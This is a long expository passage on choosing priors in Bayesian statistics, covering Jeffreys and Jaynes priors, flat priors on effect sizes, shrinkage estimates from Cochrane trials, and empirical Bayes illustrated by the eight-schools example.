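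Measuring age from 50 removes β from the prediction at that age, leaving α as the log odds, but 85% of draws still give a probability below 1% or above 99%. The logistic distribution that makes the probability flat has a standard deviation of 1.8, so a "vague" prior with a standard deviation of 25 is about fourteen times too wide.

Seaman, Seaman and Stamey (2012) used this regression, with these priors, as the leading example in *Hidden Dangers of Specifying Noninformative Priors*. They plotted the curves of risk against age that the priors imply, and most stayed at 0 or 1. In *Reflecting about Selecting Noninformative Priors*, Kamary and Robert (2014) reworked all four examples from the earlier paper and judged its warning overstated.

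Kamary and Robert accept that the simulated curves are absurd, but they blame the particular prior, which gives both coefficients the same spread although βx varies about fifty times as much as α. They fitted a logistic regression that separates genuine from counterfeit Swiss banknotes by length, where the maximum likelihood estimate of the slope is −1.09. With normal priors of standard deviation 10, 25, 100 and 900 on both coefficients, the posterior mean of the slope was −0.02, −0.09, −0.64 and −1.11 respectively. The estimated intercept is 233, so a prior with a standard deviation of 25 puts almost no probability near it and pulls the slope toward zero too. A flat prior, a Jeffreys prior and a prior scaled to the predictor all gave a slope of about −1.10.

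This agreement comes from the data. A flat prior on the coefficients is the limit of ever wider normal priors, so it favours curves stuck at 0 and 1 even more heavily than they do, but the data from the 200 banknotes outweigh it. The priors that failed here were also ones a user might have chosen to express vagueness.

In the example on covariance matrices, several regressions share a distribution of coefficients. Seaman and colleagues objected to a prior that concentrates the spread of that distribution near zero and proposed a more diffuse one. Kamary and Robert simulated four regressions with 36 observations each and found that the choice of prior barely affected the coefficients but changed the estimated spread of the slopes from about 0.4 to 2.3. They regard this as natural because the data contain little information about the spread, but it would matter to anyone studying how much the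 regressions differ. They dismiss as artificial the example about the share of a treatment's effect that a marker captures, because a prior that keeps the share between 0 and 1 removes the problem.

The last example is an evenness index, which is 1 when eight categories have equal shares and 0 when one category has everything. A flat prior on the shares gives the index a prior mean of 0.83, so it strongly favours evenness. Kamary and Robert varied the prior on the shares from flat to one that favours a few dominant categories. With 10,000 observations, every prior gave a posterior mean close to 0.40. With 50 observations, the flat prior gave 0.45 and the most uneven prior gave 0.31. That gap is more than twice the posterior standard deviation they report for one of their priors, although they call the posteriors at this sample size almost similar. They do endorse the advice to look at induced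 priors, as long as the analyst has some intuition about the quantity in question.

### The Jeffreys prior

Another response is to let a rule choose the scale. In 1946 Jeffreys proposed one that leads to the same prior whichever scale the analyst starts from. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how much the data can be expected to reveal about a parameter near a given value:

$$I(\theta) = -E\left[\frac{\partial^{2}}{\partial\theta^{2}}\ln p(y\mid\theta)\right]$$

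For a single parameter θ, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to √I(θ), where I is the Fisher information. For several parameters, I is a matrix and the prior is proportional to the square root of its determinant. On a new scale φ, the information for a single parameter is I(θ)(dθ/dφ)², so its square root is √I(θ) multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, the same factor as in the change-of-variables rule.

For y heads in n tosses, the log likelihood is y ln θ + (n − y) ln(1 − θ) plus a constant. Its second derivative is −y/θ² − (n − y)/(1 − θ)². The expected value of y is nθ, so

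$$I(\theta) = \frac{n}{\theta} + \frac{n}{1-\theta} = \frac{n}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

The Jeffreys prior is thus the Beta(½, ½) distribution, with density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)). It is flat on the scale arcsin √θ, which is favoured because a given number of tosses is about equally informative everywhere along it. Different results then shift the likelihood without much changing its shape. Repeated sampling also gives a reason to use this prior. Kass and Wasserman report a 1963 proof by Welch and Peers that, for a single parameter, the coverage error of one-sided credible intervals shrinks like 1/n under this prior, but generally only like 1/√n under others.

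Jeffreys' rule depends on the whole design of the experiment, including outcomes that didn't occur. If an experimenter tosses the coin until the seventh head appears, the Fisher information is different and the Jeffreys prior becomes 1/(θ√(1 − θ)). Suppose the result is 7 heads and 3 tails. The posterior mean is 0.682 if the experimenter planned ten tosses and 0.667 if they planned to stop at the seventh head, although the likelihoods are proportional. Many Bayesians reject this dependence on the design because they hold that proportional likelihoods should lead to the same conclusions.

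With several parameters, the rule can go badly wrong. For a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation, it gives the prior 1/σ². Jeffreys rejected this in favour of 1/σ because, if the rule were extended to many means, an analyst with 30 observations would be no less certain about each of ten means than about a single one. Kass and Wasserman describe a clearer case, with n pairs of measurements where each pair has its own mean and all share one variance. Under the rule, the posterior mean of the variance converges to half the true value as n grows, while the prior 1/σ gives the right answer. To get 1/σ, Jeffreys had to treat means separately from other parameters, a judgment that his formula didn't supply. For Student's t distribution, the rule also gives different priors depending on which parameters the analyst groups together.

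### Transformation groups

The physicist Edwin Jaynes, in *Prior Probabilities* (1968), started from the requirement that two people with the same prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. So if a change of units or origin turns a problem into one that looks the same, the prior must have the same form before and after. Jaynes thus applied indifference to whole problems, rather than to events as Laplace had.

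Suppose two observers time the same random events with clocks that run at different speeds, so one measures a rate λ and the other measures qλ. If neither knows anything about the time scale, they should use the same function f as their prior. The change-of-variables rule then requires f(λ) = q f(qλ) for every q, and the only solution is f proportional to 1/λ. The same reasoning for an unknown mean and standard deviation gives a prior proportional to 1/σ.

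Jaynes imagined a population of people with conflicting beliefs about a chance of success θ. Everyone receives the same new evidence and updates by Bayes' theorem, which adds the same amount to each person's log odds. He called the population completely ignorant if the distribution of beliefs is unchanged afterwards. This must hold for a shift of any size, so the distribution must be flat in the log odds, which means its density in θ is proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)).

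Jaynes defended this result with the example of a chemist who finds an unlabelled compound and sees one sample dissolve in water. Chemists would expect every further sample to dissolve, but the uniform prior gives the next one only a ⅔ probability of dissolving. Under Jaynes's prior, one success and one failure lead to a uniform posterior, so he read the uniform prior as the knowledge that both outcomes are possible. That assumption suits a coin better than a compound. His prior leaves the posterior improper until the data include both outcomes.

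The three priors for a chance can now be compared.

| Prior | Density on θ, up to a constant | Flat on | Prior probability that θ is below 0.01 or above 0.99 | Posterior mean after 7 heads in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes and Laplace | 1 | θ | 2% | 0.667 |
| Jeffreys | 1/√(θ(1 − θ)) | arcsin √θ | 13% | 0.682 |
| Jaynes | 1/(θ(1 − θ)) | Log odds | Undefined; the limit is 100% | 0.700 |

In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), Jaynes applied the method to Bertrand's chord, which he pictured as a long straw tossed onto a circle. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so a definite answer can't depend on either. Requiring the same distribution on a smaller concentric circle rules out uniform endpoints, and requiring it on a slightly displaced circle rules out uniform midpoints, leaving only the answer ½. Jaynes and a colleague then tossed broom straws from a standing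 position onto a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords fitted the predicted distribution closely.

The experiment shows that clumsily tossed straws behave as Jaynes said, but Bertrand didn't specify that the chords come from tossed straws. Drory (2015) argues that the symmetries don't single out one answer either, because how they translate into equations depends on the process imagined to generate the chords. Depending on the process, the same symmetries can lead to any of Bertrand's three answers. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, divides proposed solutions into those that split the question into several problems and those that, like Jaynes's, add what is needed to make it a single well-posed one. If Drory is right, the process must be added, and it is a fact about the world that indifference can't provide.

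The method assumes a list of changes that leave the problem the same. If the list is too short, it only partly determines the prior. If Jaynes had assumed indifference to the unit of measurement but not to the origin, the prior for a mean and standard deviation would have been k(μ)/σ, where k can be any function. Even a full list can be ambiguous. Kass and Wasserman explain that the shifts and rescalings of a normal model define two natural invariant priors, 1/σ² and 1/σ, depending on whether the transformations act from the left or the right.

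They also give an example from the statistician Peter McCullagh that brings back the original difficulty. If x follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, then so does 1/x. Someone who records x gets 1/σ as the favoured invariant prior, but someone who records 1/x and applies the same rule gets 1/(σ(μ² + σ²)) after translating back to the parameters for x.

Jaynes conceded that the symmetries are idealisations. No earthly problem stays the same when it is moved from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula, so a prior that assumes shifts of any size make no difference can hold only over some finite range.

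### Maximum entropy

Jaynes's other principle, maximum entropy, was meant for cases where some facts are known, such as an average. Among all distributions that fit those facts, it selects the one with the highest entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all we know is a finite list of possible values, that distribution is uniform. A known average tilts the probabilities smoothly towards higher or lower values.

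The principle needs information precise enough to test a distribution against. Jaynes's example of information that is too vague is that "Jones was very pleased" at the suggestion that a parameter might exceed 100. The principle also inherits the problem of how to divide the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman, drawing on the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, consider someone who records a die's top face and whether the spots visible on its sides add up to less than, the same as, or more than the number on top. There are 14 possible records, and giving each a probability of 1/14 does not give each top face a probability of 1/6.

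Maximum entropy can also conflict with Bayes' theorem. Suppose we know that a die's average roll is 3.5, so maximum entropy gives each face a probability of 1/6. We then learn that the roll was odd. Conditioning gives 1, 3 and 5 a probability of 1/3 each, but maximising the entropy again, with "odd" as a constraint alongside the average, gives them 0.22, 0.32 and 0.47.

For a continuous parameter, the natural formula −∫ p ln p dx changes its value with the scale. Jaynes replaced it with

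$$H = -\int p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

where m is a reference measure that transforms in the same way as p, so that H is the same on every scale. But if the analyst knows only the range of x, the distribution with the highest entropy is m itself. In the cube factory, a reference measure that is flat on the side gives ½, and one that is flat on the volume gives ⅛. Jaynes recognised this and relied on transformation groups to supply m. Kass and Wasserman call the method "rather circular" for continuous parameters, since choosing m is almost as hard as choosing a prior.

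Their review found that hardly anyone still claimed that a particular prior was truly noninformative. Researchers had turned to comparing candidate priors by their results, such as how often their credible intervals contain the true value in repeated samples.

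## Flat priors on effect sizes: when the data settle the matter and when they do not

Analysts who put a flat prior on an effect size by default rely on the data to outweigh it, which they do in many problems.

### When the prior drops out

The psychologists Ward Edwards and Harold Lindman and the statistician Leonard Savage made this defence precise in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research* (1963). Under their principle of stable estimation, an analyst may use a flat prior in place of the prior they really hold if three things are true:

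1. Almost all the area under the likelihood lies within a short range of parameter values.
2. The analyst's real prior density is nearly constant across that range.
3. The real prior density is nowhere enormously higher outside the range than inside it.

The posterior is then close to the rescaled likelihood, which is what a flat prior gives. The third condition is needed because a tall enough spike in the prior outside the range could outweigh the data. Suppose the likelihood has 1/10,000 as much area outside the range as inside, and the prior density outside is at most 100 times its lowest value inside. The posterior probability outside the range is then below 100 × 1/10,000, or 1%. The analyst can check this without knowing their exact prior.

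The share of girls among newborns, about 48.5%, illustrates the principle. The United States has roughly 4 million births a year. The table compares four priors on a small sample of births and on a full year of births.

| Prior on the share of girls | Posterior mean, 36 girls in 75 births | Posterior mean, 1,940,000 girls in 4 million births |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 48.1% | 48.500% |
| Beta(½, ½) | 48.0% | 48.500% |
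| Beta(1000, 1000), concentrated near 50% | 49.9% | 48.501% |
| Beta(100, 1), with a mean of 99% | 77.3% | 48.501% |

With 4 million births the standard error is 0.025 percentage points. Even the last prior, which suits someone who expects nearly every baby to be a girl, moves the estimate by only a twentieth of a standard error. A prior that is uniform between 49% and 51% and zero elsewhere would still fail, because no amount of data can put probability on a value outside that range.

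The Bernstein–von Mises theorem covers the general case. As observations accumulate, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, with the usual standard error as its standard deviation, for any prior whose density is continuous and positive around the true value. The model must be correct, with a fixed number of parameters and a smooth likelihood, and the data must be able to distinguish parameter values. The true value must not lie on the edge of the parameter's range. Under these conditions the standard error shrinks like 1/√n, while the prior's effect on the estimate shrinks like 1/n. But the theorem describes a limit, so an analyst with 3,000 observations still has to check whether the approximation is close enough.

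### Attractive parents and their daughters

A flat prior was not a good enough approximation for the survey of 3,000 people that Gelman and colleagues reanalyse. Kanazawa's 2007 paper *Beautiful parents have more daughters* used data in which interviewers had rated people's attractiveness from 1 to 5 and the sex of their children was recorded later. A regression on the whole scale gave 3.0 percentage points more girls for a two-step rise in attractiveness, with a standard error of 2.7, which is weak evidence of an effect. The published analysis instead compared the top category with the other four and found 8 points more girls among the most attractive parents, with a standard error of 3.3.

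Gelman and colleagues set aside the concern that this comparison was one of several possible ones and take the 8 points at face value. With a flat prior on the difference, the posterior is normal with mean 8 and standard deviation 3.3, which gives a 99.2% chance that attractive parents have more girls and a 50% chance that the difference is above 8 points. A flat prior on the log odds would give practically the same posterior, because the probabilities are all far from 0 and 1.

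A flat prior leaves out what is already known about sex ratios. The share of girls hardly varies between populations, apart from cases such as selective abortion, infanticide and famine. In the United States it differs by about half a percentage point between white and black babies, and by similar or smaller amounts with the mother's age or the season. A single rating by an interviewer is unlikely to predict the share of girls better than these factors do, and Gelman and colleagues rule out a true difference of even 1 percentage point.

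A normal prior centred on zero can express this knowledge. If the estimate is b, its standard error is s and the prior has standard deviation τ, the posterior is also normal, with

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\tau^{2}}{\tau^{2}+s^{2}}\,b, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^{2}s^{2}}{\tau^{2}+s^{2}}}$$

The fraction multiplying b is the share of the estimate that remains after shrinkage. For τ = 0.5 points, it is 0.25/(0.25 + 10.89) = 0.022, which shrinks the estimate from 8 points to about 0.18.

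| Standard deviation of the prior, in points | Part of the estimate kept | Posterior mean, in points | Chance the difference is positive | Chance it exceeds 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 8.0 | 99.2% | 98% |
| 10 | 90% | 7.2 | 98.9% | 98% |
| 3.3 | 50% | 4.0 | 96% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 2.2% | 0.18 | 64% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.09% | 0.007 | 53% | Practically zero |

Gelman and colleagues use the last two priors and regard 0.1 as fully informative and 0.5 as weakly informative. These priors decide the answer, and they should, because they rest on what is known from many millions of births. The survey would need about 3.3 million people to bring its standard error down to 0.1 points and so count for as much as the tightest prior.

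The second condition for stable estimation fails because a well-informed prior falls steeply to almost nothing across the range where the likelihood is concentrated, about 1.5 to 14.5 points. Gelman and colleagues add that the same survey would be large enough to study true differences of 5 points or more. That is generous to the published comparison, since 5 points is only 1.5 of its standard errors.

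### Magnitude and sign

Background knowledge rules out a flat prior on sex ratios, but van Zwet's argument against flat priors on regression coefficients does not depend on knowledge of the subject.

Suppose b is an unbiased, normally distributed estimate of an effect β. Its size, |b|, is on average larger than |β|, because noise around a small effect pushes the estimate away from zero in both directions. If the true effect is exactly zero, |b| still averages 0.8 standard errors. A sensible estimate of the magnitude should therefore be smaller than |b|. A flat prior gives

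$$E(|\beta| \mid b) = |b| + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;s\,e^{-b^{2}/2s^{2}} - 2|b|\,\Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{|b|}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. This is always larger than |b|. When the estimate is one standard error from zero, the expected magnitude is 1.17 standard errors. At two standard errors it is 2.02, so the excess soon becomes negligible, but the correction never goes in the right direction.

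No prior that is symmetric about zero with a single peak there gives a higher posterior probability that β has the same sign as b than the flat prior's Φ(|b|/s). Van Zwet states this result and credits it essentially to George Casella and Roger Berger. The 99.2% for attractive parents is therefore the highest probability that any such prior could give.

This is because any symmetric single-peaked prior around zero is a mixture of uniform distributions, each running from −c to c for some c. Under one of these uniform distributions, the odds that the effect is positive are the area under the likelihood from 0 to c divided by the area from −c to 0. When the estimate is positive, these odds grow with c, because the likelihood at c is e^(2bc/s²) times as high as at −c. The mixture's odds are a weighted average of the odds for its intervals, so they cannot exceed the limit as c goes to infinity,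 which is the odds under a flat prior. The result doesn't cover someone who expects a treatment to help more than harm, since that person's prior isn't symmetric around zero.

### Priors scaled to the standard error

Van Zwet's replacement, the default prior from the death-rate ratio example, is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s. Under this prior, b has variance 2s² before the data arrive, and the posterior probability of a positive effect is Φ(b/(s√2)). His theoretical reason for choosing it is that this probability is then uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the prior doesn't favour confident conclusions about the sign over hesitant ones. The prior halves every estimate. For a result 1.96 standard errors from zero, it lowers the probability of the right sign from 97.5% to 92%.

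For attractive parents, s is 3.3 points, so the default prior gives an estimate of 4 points and a 96% chance of a positive difference, which is still absurd. Van Zwet advises against using this prior when there is outside information. He also excludes intercepts, because there is no reason to expect them to be near zero, and problems with many effects at once, where the prior can be estimated from the data. Finally, he excludes results with two-sided p-values below 0.001, because the prior gives them a probability of only 2% and they are better treated as evidence against the prior.

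Van Zwet argues that a prior can depend on the sample size, even though a larger trial doesn't make a drug weaker, because researchers who expect small effects recruit more people. In *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error of estimates*, van Zwet and Gelman (2020) add that conclusions should not depend on the units or on whether A is compared with B or B with A. They prove that this requires the ratio of the effect β to its standard error s to be symmetric about zero and independent of s.

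They also admit that the method breaks Bayes' rule. Suppose a researcher studies 100 people, then 300 more, and gets the same estimate b both times. Using the first posterior as the prior for the new data gives a final estimate of 0.8b, while pooling all 400 people and scaling the default prior to the smaller standard error gives 0.5b.

For the same reason, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem doesn't apply. The prior narrows as fast as the likelihood, so the estimate stays at half of b however many people take part. Van Zwet and Gelman solve this by giving β/s a Student-t prior, whose heavier tails let the posterior converge to the likelihood if β is not zero. They suggest a Cauchy distribution with scale 1 as a starting point when no better information exists. It shrinks estimates within two standard errors of zero by about half and barely changes precise ones.

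### Evidence from 23,551 clinical trials

The harm a flat prior does depends on how large real effects are compared with their standard errors. Nobody can observe this signal-to-noise ratio for a single trial, but van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*, showed how to estimate its distribution across many trials. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, applied the method to the main efficacy results of 23,551 randomised medical trials in the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews.

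Each trial's z statistic, its estimate divided by its standard error, equals the signal-to-noise ratio plus standard normal noise. Van Zwet and colleagues fitted a mixture of four normal distributions, all centred on zero, to the z statistics. Since the noise has variance 1, subtracting 1 from the variance of each component gives the distribution of the signal-to-noise ratio. For example, a component with standard deviation 1.74 becomes one with standard deviation 1.42. They then drew a million ratios from this distribution, added noise to each to get a simulated z statistic and P value, and added fresh noise to the same ratio to simulate an exact replication of the trial.

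The median power was 13%. Power is the probability that a trial reaches statistical significance, meaning a two-sided P value of 0.05 or less. A trial of a treatment with no effect has 5% power. Only 12% of the trials had the 80% power that designers commonly aim for. The table gives some of the results by P value.

| P value of the trial | Share of trials | Median ratio of estimated to true effect | 95% intervals that contain the true effect | Estimates with the right sign | Replications significant in the same direction |
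|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 33% | 1.67 | 97% | 79% | 15% |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 7% | 1.74 | 94% | 91% | 26% |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 10% | 1.56 | 90% | 95% | 37% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 4% | 1.35 | 87% | 99% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 11% | 1.16 | 89% | 100% | 86% |

For P values between 0.01 and 0.05, a flat prior implies that the median ratio of estimated to true effect is about 1 and that the 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true effect. It also implies a 97.5% to 99.5% chance that the estimate has the right sign and a 50% to 67% chance of successful replication. In the real data, the intervals miss twice as often as a flat prior implies, and half of the estimates are at least 56% too large. The gap remains at P = 0.001, where the flat-prior formula gives an 83% chance of successful replication, but *Understanding statistics for biomedical research through the lens of replication*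 (2025) reports a Cochrane figure of 64%.

This is consistent with the guarantee behind confidence intervals, since 95% of the intervals across all the trials contain the true effect. The proportion is 97% for trials with P values above 0.05 and 89% for the rest, so the error appears only when a reader applies the 95% average to a single trial whose P value they have seen.

The calculation assumes part of its conclusion. A mixture of normals centred on zero is symmetric with a single peak, so by the Casella–Berger result it had to give less confidence in the sign than a flat prior, and the data determined only how much less. Van Zwet and colleagues defend the assumption as realistic because it amounts to small ratios being more common than large ones. Some support comes from the nonparametric estimates in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026), which don't impose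 such a shape and also show low replicability at conventional thresholds.

### Is a given trial a typical one?

The Cochrane figures apply to a new trial only if the reader has no reason to expect its statistical properties to differ from those of a random trial in the database, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Van Zwet and colleagues concede that the database isn't a random sample of all trials, because a trial gets in when someone happens to be interested in the treatment. They also concede that readers always know something that sets a trial apart, such as the disease or the sponsor, and may prefer to build a prior from that information.

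The choice of comparison group can greatly change how much a prior shrinks an estimate. Van Zwet and Gelman estimated one prior from 86 replications of psychology experiments and another from 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials, the large late-stage trials of new drugs. The psychology prior divides an estimate 1.96 standard errors from zero by 1.7, while the phase 3 prior divides it by only 1.15. A flat prior leaves the estimate unchanged and van Zwet's default prior halves it, so the flat prior is the better approximation of the two for phase 3 trials.

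The philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to the whole approach. In a footnote to her post *A Blizzard of Power Puzzles Replicate in Meta-Research* (2026), she is sarcastic about researchers who invent a "superpopulation of treatments" and treat the one at hand as a random draw from it. In *‘Low power’ and an all too standard error* (2026), she argues that exaggeration comes from reporting the observed result as the estimate without its standard error. In her view, a significance test supports only claims that the effect exceeds a lower bound one or two standard errors below the observed result. Anyone who infers that the true effect is larger than a just-significant result is using a method that is wrong half the time.

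Mayo accepts that the observed result overstates the true effect whenever the test had little power to detect that effect, and she is right that an estimate without its standard error is a poor summary. But the 90% coverage in the table is for intervals, which do include the standard error. She could correctly answer that the 95% was never meant for trials grouped by their P values, but then a reader who wants a probability for a particular trial needs a prior.

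### Pooled trials and later evaluations

The choice of prior matters less when several trials test the same treatment. If the prior is centred on zero and its standard deviation equals the standard error of one trial, the posterior mean after one trial is half the trial's estimate. Pooling nine such trials with the same true effect cuts the standard error to a third, and the posterior mean is then 90% of the pooled estimate. Most meta-analyses have a reasonably good signal-to-noise ratio, so priors estimated from the Cochrane data usually give much the same pooled effect as a flat prior. Dishonest or incomplete evidence is often a bigger problem, and shrinking the result towards zero doesn't reliably fix it.

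The exception is the variation in true effects between trials. Van Zwet, Więcek and Gelman (2024), in *Meta-analysis with a single study*, point out that about 75% of Cochrane meta-analyses have five or fewer studies, too few to estimate it reliably. The prior on this variation then affects the width of the interval for the average effect.

They estimated priors for the average effect and the variation between trials from 18,368 trials in 1,635 meta-analyses, and tested them on a simulated copy of the database in which they knew the true effects. The priors reduced the typical error in estimating a trial's own effect from 0.38 to 0.29 standard deviations of the outcome. Among the significant trials, the usual intervals contained the true effect 90% of the time and the Bayesian intervals 95%. The usual interval from one significant trial contained the average effect across similar trials only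 63% of the time, because it ignores the variation between trials. The Bayesian interval contained that average 94% of the time.

This test favours the Bayesian method, because they drew the simulated effects from the distribution that supplied its priors. They therefore also scored both methods on the real trials, comparing each trial's estimate with the average of the other trials in the same meta-analysis. The Bayesian method's gain in mean squared error was 0.19 on the real trials, against 0.16 in the simulation. When the true effect is large, however, the ordinary estimate is more accurate than the shrunken one. An earlier comparison on Cochrane trials, *Evaluating a shrinkage estimator for the treatment effect in clinical trials*, also favoured shrinkage on error, bias and coverage.

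Published abstracts are harder to learn from than Cochrane trials because insignificant results are often missing from the abstracts. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals*, worked with 326,060 z statistics from medical abstracts. To limit the effect of selective reporting, they used only those at least 2.1 in absolute value and assumed that, above this level, the chance of publication doesn't depend on the result. The assumption fails if, say, researchers compute 20 results and report the largest.

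Chen and colleagues use the example of a trial in which a decolonisation treatment reduced infections with the bacterium MRSA. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of infection, was 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.96. They would shrink the z statistic from −2.22 to between −1.49 and −1.39, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.8. They put the chance that an exact replication would be significant in the same direction at 31% to 33%, and the chance that the treatment reduces infections at 90.7% or more. A flat prior gives 57% and 98.7%. They report ranges because an estimated prior can be wrong too, and the answers can be highly sensitive to it.

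Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, extended the analysis to 16 collections covering about 180,000 studies in fields from economics to ecology, and adjusted for publication bias. For results exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, a flat prior gives a 97.5% chance of the right sign and a 50% chance of a successful replication. Across the collections, their estimates ranged from 81% to 97% for the sign and from 30% to 44% for replication. In nine collections the estimated chance of the right sign was 96% or 97%, so there the flat prior was nearly right about the sign but still too optimistic about replication. They warn against applying these figures to studies whose design or honesty is in doubt.

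## Maximum marginal likelihood as a flat prior on the hyperparameters

Van Zwet and colleagues fitted the width of their Cochrane prior to the trials' z statistics rather than choosing it by judgment. Fitting a prior to data is called empirical Bayes. Its most common form is maximum marginal likelihood, in which the analyst picks the hyperparameters, often a mean and a spread, that make the observed data most probable. The analyst doesn't specify a prior for the hyperparameters (a hyperprior). Leaving out the hyperprior has the same effect as assuming a flat one, just as leaving out a prior on the parameters does.

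### Coaching in eight schools

Donald Rubin's 1981 analysis of coaching for the verbal part of the SAT, an American college entrance test, is a standard teaching example. Eight high schools each ran a separate experiment. The estimated gains were 28, 8, −3, 7, −1, 1, 18 and 12 points, with standard errors of 15, 10, 16, 11, 9, 11, 10 and 18.

Let θⱼ be the true effect in school j, yⱼ its estimate and sⱼ its standard error. The usual model has two levels:

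$$y_j \sim N(\theta_j, s_j^2), \qquad \theta_j \sim N(\mu, \tau^2)$$

The hyperparameters are μ, the average effect, and τ, the spread of true effects between schools. If τ is 0, coaching has the same effect in every school, and if τ is very large, one school's results are almost no help in estimating the effect in another.

Write η for the pair (μ, τ) and h(η) for its hyperprior. The joint density of everything is p(y | θ) p(θ | η) h(η). Integrating over the school effects θ leaves h(η) untouched, because it doesn't involve θ, so

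$$p(\eta \mid y) \propto h(\eta)\int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta \mid \eta)\,d\theta = h(\eta)\,m(y \mid \eta)$$

The posterior of the hyperparameters is therefore proportional to the hyperprior h times the marginal likelihood m. If h is constant, the maximum marginal likelihood estimate is the posterior mode, just as the maximum likelihood estimate is under a flat prior. According to *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026), I. J. Good, who called the method type II maximum likelihood, already treated it as an approximation to the posterior mode under a diffuse hyperprior.

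For the schools, the integral makes each yⱼ normal with mean μ and variance sⱼ² + τ², so m is a product of eight normal densities. It peaks at μ = 7.7 and τ = 0. The variance of the eight estimates is 109, while the average squared standard error is 166, so noise alone would usually produce more scatter than the schools show. The best-fitting variance between schools would be negative if that were allowed, so the estimate is zero. Every school, including those whose own estimates were 28 and −3, then gets the pooled estimate of 7.7 points with a standard error of 4.1.

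The table shows how much depends on τ. In each row, μ has a flat prior and has been averaged out.

| Spread τ, in points | Marginal likelihood, relative to its peak | Posterior mean, school that measured 28 | Posterior standard deviation, same school | Posterior mean, school that measured −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7.7 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 9.9 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 14.2 | 9.2 | 3.1 |
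| 20 | 0.05 | 21.0 | 12.4 | 0.6 |
| Averaged over τ with a flat prior | | 11.4 | 8.3 | 5.1 |

The data are only 1.25 times as probable with no spread as with a spread of 5 points. That is very weak evidence that coaching works equally well in all eight schools.

### One peak, many flat priors

The marginal likelihood is a probability of the data, not a density on the hyperparameter, so changing the hyperparameter's scale introduces no Jacobian. Using the variance τ² instead of τ moves points on the curve horizontally but doesn't change their heights. The peak is therefore at the same spread on every scale, whereas a flat prior on τ and a flat prior on τ² express different beliefs.

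In the eight schools example, a flat prior on τ gives a 21% posterior probability that the spread exceeds 10 points, while a flat prior on τ² gives 49%. Each posterior has its mode at zero on the scale where its prior is flat, and zero is also the maximum marginal likelihood estimate. But when the same posterior from the flat prior on τ² is expressed on the τ scale, its mode is about 7.5 points.

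So maximum marginal likelihood doesn't commit an analyst to any one hyperprior, just as the coin's maximum likelihood estimate didn't commit anyone to a flat prior. But describing the estimate as the most probable value of the hyperparameter does require a hyperprior, and a flat one on some scale is what makes the description true whatever the data. The analyst also has to say which scale. On the scale of ln τ, the peak lies at minus infinity, and a flat prior gives no valid posterior.

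Even after the scale is chosen, the mode can be a poor summary of the posterior. Under a flat prior on τ, the posterior density is highest at zero, but τ has only a 10% chance of being below 1 point and a 52% chance of being above 5.

### What a frequentist can answer

A frequentist can reply that the method involves no prior on the hyperparameters. Once the school effects are averaged out, m(y | η) is an ordinary likelihood for a model with parameters η, and maximising it is ordinary maximum likelihood. Rizzelli, Rousseau and Petrone (2024) describe the method this way in *Empirical Bayes in Bayesian learning*. The method assigns no probabilities to values of η. It also gives the same answer on every scale, which counts in its favour.

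There is a justification by prediction too. If the observations arrive one at a time, the chain rule of probability gives

$$\ln m(y \mid \eta) = \sum_{i} \ln p(y_i \mid y_1,\dots,y_{i-1},\eta)$$

Each term measures how well the model with that η predicted the next observation from the earlier ones. Choosing the η with the highest total score requires no belief about η.

The frequentist's position is strongest when the prior describes a real population. As *Empirical Bayes for Data Integration* explains, Bayesian inference has a purely frequentist interpretation exactly when the prior matches the true data-generating distribution. With thousands of trials, the true effects have a real distribution that the analyst can estimate. Rizzelli and colleagues distinguish this from the common case of a single fixed parameter, such as one coin's chance of heads. That parameter wasn't drawn from a population,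 so there is no true prior for the estimated prior to approximate.

These answers support the choice of η but not the claim that coaching probably has the same effect in all eight schools, which is a probability statement about τ.

### Plugging in one value

After estimating the hyperparameters, most analysts plug the estimates into the prior as if they were known in advance. This shortcut is separate from the flat hyperprior. An analyst can put an informative hyperprior on τ and still plug in its posterior mode, or keep the flat hyperprior and average over all values of τ.

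The first and last rows of the table both use a flat prior for τ, so they differ only because one plugs in a single estimate of τ and the other averages over it. For the school that measured 28 points, averaging over τ doubles the standard deviation from 4.1 to 8.3. The chance that this school's true effect exceeds 28 points is about 4% after averaging, but about 1 in 3 million with τ fixed at zero.

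Dennis Lindley reportedly said that only an empirical Bayesian was worse than a frequentist. Polson and colleagues defend his criticism of empirical Bayes. The method uses the data once to choose the prior and again to update it, which makes the resulting intervals too narrow by an amount that depends on how precisely the data determine the hyperparameters. The answer also changes if the analyst estimates η by matching averages instead of maximising the marginal likelihood, even with the same data and likelihood. Polson and colleagues instead recommend the approach Lindley and John Deely proposed in 1981, which puts a proper hyperprior on η and averages over it. They argue that modern computing has removed most of the practical reason for using empirical Bayes.

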